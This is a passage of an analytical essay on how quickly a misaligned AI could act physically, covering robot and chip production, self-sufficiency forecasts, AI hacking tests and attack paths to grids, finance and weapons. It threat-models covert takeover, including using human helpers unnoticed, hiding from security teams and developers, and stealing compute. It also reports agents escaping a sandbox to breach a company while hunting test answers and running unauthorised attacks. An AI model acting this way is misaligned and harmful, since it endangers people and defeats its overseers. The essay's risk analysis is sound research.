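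Laboratories don't always make the best decision, so some of the agents' choices that were counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Still, the test illustrates how more time could be lost on badly chosen experiments than on choosing them. GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per decision, whereas a single useless experiment can waste weeks.

### How much of the waiting can robots remove?

A round of experiments in a biology laboratory includes two kinds of delay. The first comes from preparing samples, waiting for deliveries, queueing for machines and repairing what breaks. Better robots and organisation can shorten all of these. The second is the time the biology itself takes, such as for cells to divide or a reaction to finish, which robots can't shorten by working faster.

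The protein project took six months, but its six 20-hour reactions added up to five days, less than 3% of that time. If everything else had been instantaneous, the project could have been about 36 times as fast.

Few biological projects have that much room for improvement. GPT-5's task was unusually quick because it involved no living cells, and OpenAI says researchers who use this method can often measure results the same day. If a round instead took 20 days of handling and ten days of cell growth, perfectly automating the handling would cut it from 30 days to ten, making the work at most three times as fast.

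A quicker test, such as making proteins without cells, can shorten the biological wait itself, but it can also mislead. The cheapest recipe in the protein project yielded about 3 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.3 in the tiny wells that the robots used for most of their tests, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe yielded more than twice as much as the cheapest one in the wells, but the same amount in the tubes. Results from the wells alone could have led the researchers to rank the recipes wrongly, so they retested the most promising ones in larger containers, partly by hand.

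### What follows for an AI that has no hands?

The Active Site trial may underestimate what beginners could do under close supervision by a more capable AI. A misaligned system with expert knowledge would lack manual skill, as the trial's beginners did, but it wouldn't have to think of the right question or wonder whether an answer was nonsense. If it worked through human helpers, it could ask for photographs at every step and correct mistakes as they happened, which few participants arranged for themselves.

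The trial may also overestimate what participants could do outside it. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. Nobody had to combine the results into a finished product. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project. Anyone working in secret would have to do both.

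A low success rate per person is less reassuring if the system has many helpers. If each of 20 beginners had an independent 6% chance of completing the core tasks, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one would succeed. Real chances wouldn't be independent, since one piece of wrong advice could make all 20 fail. More helpers would also make it more likely that someone realises what the work is for.

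Robotic laboratories could replace some of those helpers, but not yet all. People had to load Ginkgo's machines, buy ingredients and work out why results were unreliable. An AI that depended on such a laboratory would need the staff to cooperate, or at least not to ask what the experiments were for. More automation would mean fewer people involved, and so less chance that somebody would notice something wrong.

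These results matter most for the known-pathogen scenario, because someone designing a new pathogen would still have to wait for test results, even with better instructions and faster robots. The known-pathogen route counts as mixed, rather than slower, only if the AI has skilled helpers. An AI that could quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers would therefore make the route mixed. The models of mid-2025 mostly couldn't do this within eight weeks. It is unknown whether today's models can, because nobody has published a trial that measures it.

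## How long would it take AI to build and maintain its own machines?

Like laboratory robots, the computers that run AI depend on people, from the miners who dig up the raw materials to the engineers who keep the power on. An AI that killed everybody would lose these workers, so if it meant to survive, it would first need machines that could do their jobs. Estimates of how long building them would take range from a few years to many decades.

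### What would self-sufficient AI have to do?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting milestone in January 2026, because people disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, power plants, factories and robots it had at that moment.

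At first, the AI might get by with software improvements that let more copies run on the same chips. These would eventually run out, and the existing machines would wear out in the meantime. To keep going, it would have to:

- maintain the power stations and the grid, and the buildings that house its chips
- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into them with lithography machines, which print the patterns using light
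- repair and replace its robots, along with the machines that make their parts
- build new data centres and power stations, find new materials when the old sources ran out, and protect its equipment from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms

AIs that wiped out humanity before they could build and maintain their own machines would, in Cotra's words, "be taking themselves down with us". This gives an AI a reason to wait, but only if it wants to survive and knows how much it depends on people.

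No machines today are close to self-sufficient. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, points out that if all the people were removed from any major sector of the economy, its output would still fall to zero. Farmers have far better machines than they did a thousand years ago, but those machines would sit idle without them. The newsletter uses the term "adequacy" for the point at which machines can barely produce something by themselves. Even then, the machines might not survive, because they would also have to replace those that wear out. If a tenth of them broke down each year and the rest could replace only half of those, their number would shrink by 5% a year and halve in about 14 years.

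Cotra's test depends on what people have built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI that knew how to run a power station with robots would still fail the test if power stations had no robots. She doesn't expect this gap between capability and deployment to last long. AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough.

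### Why do the forecasts differ by forty years?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, has a median of 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening.

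Lee and Cotra disagree first about robots' bodies. Lee doubts that today's humanoid robots can handle objects nearly as well as people do. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a robot has to grip an object firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier for a robot. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' brains, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Factories are already making thousands of humanoid robots, and if she's right, better AI could make them useful without much change to their hardware.

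Some old evidence supports Cotra's side. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with prostheses that had two rigid hooks and no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do a lot of skilled work when a human brain controls them. But employers used remote-controlled arms mainly where a person couldn't go, so these examples don't show that crude hands would be good enough for every job in a mine or a chip plant. Lee partly agrees with Cotra. He says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

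Lee worries at least as much about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut, whereas a robot might run for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. Ten million robots that each broke down once a week would need 520 million repairs a year, and the robots doing the repairs would break down too. To show how such problems slow things down, Lee uses the example of Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at walking pace. When he visited in about 2020, the robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but most places still don't have its robots. He isn't sure why, but suspects poor reliability, maintenance and thin profits.

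He also expects companies to stop short of full automation, because it's often cheaper to buy a specialised machine that does 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots could learn the remaining tasks at about the same time, much as language models did with writing essays, answering history questions and programming.

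Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a human to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Going from one robot to a billion takes about 30 doublings, so even his slower figure implies a doubling every eight months. Most of the gap between the two forecasts must therefore come from the time needed to develop the prototype.

Cotra also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence could develop tiny self-copying machines instead of relying on robots, though the evidence for this is weak.

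### How many people would an AI still need?

An AI could become much less dependent on people long before it became fully self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers wearing head-mounted cameras, with an AI telling them what to do through earpieces. They would need no special training because the AI would have the knowledge. Lee agreed this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

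Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human workers it would take. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, possibly tens of millions, because the tasks left for people are spread across the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

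Neither figure comes from a detailed count. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls. The number matters a lot for takeover scenarios because an AI that needed ten million workers would have to control something like a country, whereas one that needed a thousand could manage with a small group who were willing to help or too frightened to refuse.

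### Could robots run a chip plant?

Chip plants are a hard test of self-sufficiency because much of the knowledge needed to run them is tacit. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants working again, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

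Cotra replies that the knowledge is valuable, so companies will probably train AI on it well before anyone disappears. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

A problem for the second reply is that testing changes to chip production is slow. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant in the United States describes the problem in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a single run can take months. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and some defects appear only when the plant is producing in volume. The most advanced plants have typically needed one to two years of adjustment before enough of their chips worked. If each run took three months, even a very fast AI could complete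 only four a year when each depended on the results of the last.

Building the chip plant takes two to four years and costs $10 billion to $25 billion. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. These machines are a chokepoint because no amount of steel or labour can substitute for them.

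The Samsung engineer estimates that AI able to do all office work at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% to about 17 or 18%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. Robots would add little because advanced plants already run almost automatically, apart from maintenance and repair.

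This testimony is useful for showing where the delays are, but the engineer admits that the growth figure is a guess. The figure also covers only the next two or three years, which is about as long as it takes to build one plant. Almost nothing could increase output much in that time, so the estimate doesn't rule out far faster growth later. An AI whose only goal was survival might also use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make.

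### How many robots can factories make today?

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months since 2022. They caution against extrapolating this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which companies do use for inspection and security, reached about 81,000 and was doubling every ten months. Production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, was doubling about every eight years.

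Newer counts show the boom continuing, but their totals differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) notes that a Chinese industry group claims over 40,000 for China alone but didn't disclose how it counted. Figures for 2025 also vary, and Fortune (2026) cites one of just over 13,000.

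Few of these robots do the kind of work that self-sufficient AI would need. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% were used for entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% for manufacturing. That 13% would be fewer than 3,000 robots in half a year.

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work and demand surged. Manufacturers would first need more factories. In China they can build one in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take six to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

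The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The basic humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the 2025 output, if none are used for anything else. This limit could rise, since reducers are much easier to make than chips and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. But robots with more dexterous hands could each need three times as many reducers.

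Past emergencies offer some evidence of how quickly factories can increase production. The table shows the study's figures for the factor by which annual production grew each year, along with the doubling time implied by the faster rate.

| Product | Before the emergency | During it | Doubling time during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
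| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

The fastest cases involved governments that could order car factories to make weapons, and each lasted only a few years. A robot that could replace a human worker might attract even more money than a war, but the companies making it wouldn't have a wartime government's powers.

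If demand exploded at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume that ordinary human managers, engineers and workers run the expansion, and mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots, which could make later growth much faster.

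### How fast could robots build more robots?

Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines that possibility in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. It expects physical production to speed up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers through phones or wearable sensors and improves how factories operate. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, and organisations three times as productive if AI raised them to the level of today's best firms. The manual workforce might also double as office workers lost their jobs and moved into physical work. Together these multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds down. The real gain could be smaller because the first two factors may overlap, since the best firms do well partly by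 employing the best workers. It also depends on millions of people accepting constant instructions from a machine.

In the second stage, robots replace the remaining human workers and factories make more robots and more factories. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would then take to double:

- US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take them about two years to produce as much as they already had. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
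- A humanoid robot costs roughly $100,000. If it worked day and night with the skill of a very good worker, it could do about $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. Even without it, growth could accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. If robot-making improved at the average rate for the whole economy, the growth rate would double after every three doublings in the number of robots. Starting from a one-year doubling time, ten doublings would then take about five and a half years instead of ten.

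### How does an input–output table give a growth rate?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates the same thing from much more detailed data. He uses *input–output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables that record the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Together they show what an economy has to make to expand.

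A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, and its machines need no human operators. In a year, one machine can make four tonnes of steel or build two new machines, each containing two tonnes of steel.

| To make | Steel used up | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of steel | None | 0.25 years |
| 1 new machine | 2 tonnes | 0.5 years |

A new machine needs 2 tonnes of steel. At 0.25 years of machine time per tonne, making the steel takes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 years of machine time, and building the machine takes another 0.5 years. So each machine can, in effect, produce one more machine a year. If the economy starts with 100 machines, 50 of them can make 200 tonnes of steel in a year while the other 50 turn it into 100 new machines. If the new machines start work at the end of the year, the total doubles every year.

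Real economies have many more products, and their equipment wears out. For each product, the year's output has to cover what the industries use up, replace worn-out equipment, and add to the stock of equipment. If the stock grows at a rate *g*, the additions equal *g* times the stock. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that some mix of industries can sustain. In the example, the largest *g* is 1, or 100% a year.

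Binder applies this method to 2017 US data on 402 industries, assuming that robots and AI do all the work but production methods stay the same. He finds that output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people took half of the output for themselves, doubling would take 20 months. Making the robots and computer chips ten times as expensive barely changes the growth rate, because they are a small part of the total.

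The first doubling would take longer, because today's economy makes the wrong mix of goods for building machines. Suppose 90 of the 100 machines in the example could only make steel. The other ten would build just 20 new machines in the first year, and most of the steel would go to waste. Binder models this problem in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* (2026), using energy production as a rough measure of the size of the economy. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the modeled economy takes 4.3 years to double, then another 2.3 to double again. The number of robots grows much faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

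Growth could also be faster than the basic estimate. Factories have spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, which would make less sense if labour cost almost nothing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* (2026), Binder considers returning to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill that used more workers and less machinery. He also considers leaving out offices and other things that only humans need. He estimates that these changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

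At such speeds, construction delays become the main limit. If equipment could produce its own value in new equipment every year, and the new equipment started producing immediately, the stock would double about every eight months. If new equipment took two years to start producing, doubling would take about 20 months. Making all the equipment twice as productive would cut the doubling time from eight months to four without the delay, but only from 20 months to 14 with it. A more capable AI would therefore gain less from improving its machines than from learning to build factories faster.

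These calculations show what would be possible once machines could do everything. A commenter on the forum copy of Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objects that they give little indication of how likely it is. They also measure industries in dollars, so a product that costs little but has only one supplier hardly affects the result. For example, a shortage of ASML's machines could delay the production of advanced chips for years but barely change the table.

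### From a million robots to a billion

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The time it takes to get from 1 million robots to 1 billion depends on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1 billion | What could produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5 years | Full automation, with factories redesigned for robots and built very quickly |
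| One year | 10 years | Full automation with today's methods and nearly all output reinvested |
| Three years | 30 years | Robot production growing at about its current average rate across all types |

The most important assumption is that robots can do every necessary job, in which case their number grows as fast as the factories can copy themselves. If people still have to do some of the jobs, growth also depends on how many people are available. Binder argues that this limit matters less than it seems, because if people had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow twentyfold before running out of workers.

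That answer works for an economy with people in it, but not for an AI operating without them. Once everyone was dead, a single essential task that no machine could do would eventually stop the whole system. The number of robots could therefore grow rapidly years before they became self-sufficient, and most estimates of that growth don't show when the last human job would disappear.

The next most important assumption is how long factories take to build. A company that can open a new one in eight months can respond to its own growth much sooner than one that has to wait three years. The share of output that goes back into production and the rate at which robots wear out also matter. None of the estimates include the wait for the first million useful robots, which is what Cotra and Lee mostly disagree about. Companies would probably build those robots for their own reasons, so an AI might not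 have to start from nothing.

A billion robots may also be far more than an AI needs. Cotra thinks it would take millions of bodies to sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size. Growing from 1 million robots to 10 million requires about 3.3 doublings, which would take 20 months at the fastest rate in the table and ten years at the slowest.

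## What can an AI accomplish through computers alone?

AI agents can double in number within minutes if there are spare chips to run the copies on, while robots would take months even at the fastest rates. Trial and error is also much faster on computers. A test often takes seconds, thousands of tests can run at once, and a program can often check the results without a person. Mistakes are easier to undo, because a programmer can restore the earlier version, whereas a chemist has to make a new sample. A ten-day laboratory experiment takes 864,000 times as long as a one-second software test, which is a far larger gap than the factor of 100 in Luuk's simulations.

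In September 2026, OpenAI used this kind of search to solve a famous problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it doesn't, because the fluid's speed can become infinite even under a smooth outside force. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years for one agent working nonstop, although the agents probably duplicated some of it. They may also have built on earlier work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

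Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. Checking takes longer when people do it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a batch of other mathematical results on 6 October, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. More corrections followed later that month.

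The Navier–Stokes proof gave the agents no control over anything. The task was finished once a computer had checked the proof, and nothing outside the computer had to change. The equations also treat a fluid as continuous, but real water consists of molecules, so no water will ever reach infinite speed. Somebody could use a mathematical result to design a machine or break a code, but they would still have to build the machine or obtain something worth decoding. To gain control, an AI has to act on computers that belong to other people.

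### How well can AI break into networks?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building and securing the range with help from a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the models to find. AISI gave the models only the goal of gaining administrator control of the company's research section.

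The table combines figures from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

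The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The models succeeded by trial and error. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. The experiments all ran on computers, so a whole research project took less than a day.

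Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no security team or defensive AI was there to respond to an intrusion.
- A setup error let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking in from outside.
- The software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one of the operating system's protections for technical reasons.

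Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. That didn't necessarily make it easier to attack, since careless users and old systems are common weaknesses. AISI also notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance. The test is strong evidence that a leading model can get through a hardened network on its own when nobody is trying to stop it, but much weaker evidence about a defended network, where somebody could disconnect a machine or lock an account halfway through the attack.

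AI has quickly become better at attacking computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time on a much better protected network.

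AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. Three months later, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year rather than almost threefold. Newer models have since beaten the earlier projections.

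Tests on real products show clearer limits. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level. The difficulty ratings are evidently rough, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% at the three lower levels.

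### Have AI agents broken into real systems?

AI agents have already broken into real systems without permission. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). The agent got into the production systems that serve the company's customers. It was looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test it was taking (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*).

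According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action that Hugging Face could reconstruct took place at 02:28 on 9 July. About an hour and a half later, the attackers ran a command with full administrator rights on an outside machine. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. During a routine cyber test, AISI found an agent taking actions it had no permission to take. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through one of its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

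Other attempts seem to have achieved nothing. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists crude and apparently unsuccessful attacks on the website of Canada's national library and archives. The research group Transluce found signs of the attacks and thought they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it wasn't confident that those agents were responsible. An Anthropic model practising on randomly chosen web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam.

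These incidents are better evidence that agents will cross boundaries than that they seek power. The Hugging Face agent had a narrow goal and took an outrageous route to it. Critics in the industry blame many of the incidents on the AI companies' poor security, but the agents could also have misbehaved. The cases also can't show how often agents escape notice, since the public only hears about discovered incidents. The attempts on the Canadian site took place on 28 May and 9 June, but Transluce didn't report them to the government until 28 September.

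### What would an intruder still need?

An AI that has broken into a company can read its files and disrupt its work, but it is still far from causing a catastrophe. To cause one, it would probably have to stay undetected for a while, find money and computing power, and gain control of machinery that already exists through a network.

An AI that has to stay hidden could lose much of its speed. It can try an idea a thousand times on its own computers and learn from each failure, but a few failures on someone else's network may alert a security team. The AI could wait between attempts or avoid the riskier ones, but the attack might then take weeks instead of hours. Zero Energy couldn't measure this effect because there was no security team to alert.

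Money would probably be a smaller obstacle. Breaking into 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, at $168 each. An AI might also steal what it needed. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea used only computers to steal about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although thieves often have trouble spending such sums without being caught.

Computing power is harder to get secretly. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. But to run, the largest models need servers full of specialised chips that most companies don't own. Their owners usually track who uses them, since the chips are expensive and customers pay by the hour. A search like the Navier–Stokes one, with 10,000 agents, would be difficult to hide on stolen machines.

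An AI might not need to escape if its developer already runs it on a huge number of chips. If it could keep the developer from noticing, it could plan on those chips and use outside computers only for the final attack.

### Can a network attack reach power grids, banks and weapons?

Power grids are the easiest of the three to attack in a way that physically harms people, because operators control much of the equipment remotely. AISI has a test range that simulates industrial control systems. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's office network and never reached the industrial part. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, getting from the office network to the controls of simulated machinery.

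In December 2015, human hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had spent months inside the companies' networks, but the outage lasted at most about six hours because workers drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. A fast AI might have shortened the months of preparation to days, but it couldn't have stopped the workers from using manual switches.

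Operators can also recover from much larger failures. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because of an accidental fault in the grid. Both countries' transmission networks were running again within about 16 hours, but nobody was trying to prevent the recovery. An attacker with access to many control rooms could switch the power off again, at least until the operators disconnected their computers from the network.

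Destroying equipment would do more lasting damage. Stuxnet showed that software can break machines, and a large transformer can take years to replace because manufacturers build each one to order. An attack that wrecked hundreds of them could leave whole regions short of electricity for a long time. But the attacker would have to defeat protective devices at many sites with different machines, and some of those devices work without a network connection. Nobody has carried out such an attack on a whole country's grid, so any estimate of its difficulty is uncertain.

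Financial software already carries out transactions without a person approving each one. That makes banks and markets easy to disrupt, but much of the damage is reversible. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US regulators tightened the rules for halting trading across the whole market. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall halts it for the rest of the day. Banks also back up their records and can cancel some fraudulent payments.

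A failure that affects many companies at once takes longer to fix. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks, airlines and hospitals. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, but CrowdStrike said 97% of the affected systems were back six days later. An attacker who also destroyed the backups could cause a much longer disruption. Even so, a financial collapse would kill people mainly through shortages and disorder. These take time to develop, and governments could try to relieve them.

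Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe within an hour, but they are probably the hardest of these targets to command through a network. Nuclear states keep their launch systems separate from the internet and require people to confirm an order. The details are secret, so outsiders can't check how complete that separation is. Misleading the people who give the orders would be easier for an AI. In November 1979, a training exercise appeared on the screens of the US missile-warning centre as a real Soviet attack. Officers checked satellite and radar data and found within minutes that no missiles were coming. An AI would have to falsify several independent sources at once to defeat that kind of check, and people would still have to decide to launch.

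Drones and other automated weapons may be more exposed because their operators already control them through software, but an attacker would need a great many of them.

The break-in is therefore unlikely to be the slowest step in a catastrophe that kills millions of people. The AI would have to keep essential services down while people tried to restore them, or take control of weapons whose owners have worked hard to prevent that.

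### Can more AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

An AI could avoid some of these difficulties by first making itself much more capable. It can write the code for a new training method in minutes, but it has to train a model to find out whether the method works. That takes chips and time, even though no one has to do any physical work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks: human labour for tasks that AI can't do, and computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training the next model.

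The effect of a chip shortage depends on whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. Two things are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, as gas can replace electricity for heating. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as with shoes, where a million left shoes and ten right shoes make only ten pairs.

Extra research labour might substitute for computing power, or it might be of little use without more computing power. With more thought, a researcher might design an experiment so well that one small run replaces ten large ones. But somebody eventually has to test whether an idea works in a large model, and more thought can't reduce the computing power that test needs.

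Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows what would happen if AI increased research labour a thousandfold while computing power stayed the same. It uses a standard formula and gives both inputs equal weight at the start.

| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
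| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | None |

At a σ of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the output.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using a lot more computing power per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. For each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes.

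Leading models keep getting bigger, so a researcher who wants to test an idea at nearly full size needs more computing power each year. For their other estimate, Whitfill and Wu therefore measured computing power by the number of such experiments a company could afford. The cost of one experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

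Neither estimate is solid, because both rest on the same 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess some of the most important numbers. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. They warn that the second "could be badly wrong", since it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

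Even the higher figure wouldn't guarantee runaway progress, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, software alone could produce an explosion only under conditions in which a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one too, which they find fairly implausible.

The disagreement is mainly about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. An AI that can learn nearly everything it needs from small models can run many tests on the chips it already has, but if important effects appear only in the largest models, it has to wait for those models. Better data on past research could help settle this, but AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power.

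### How much AI research can AI do already?

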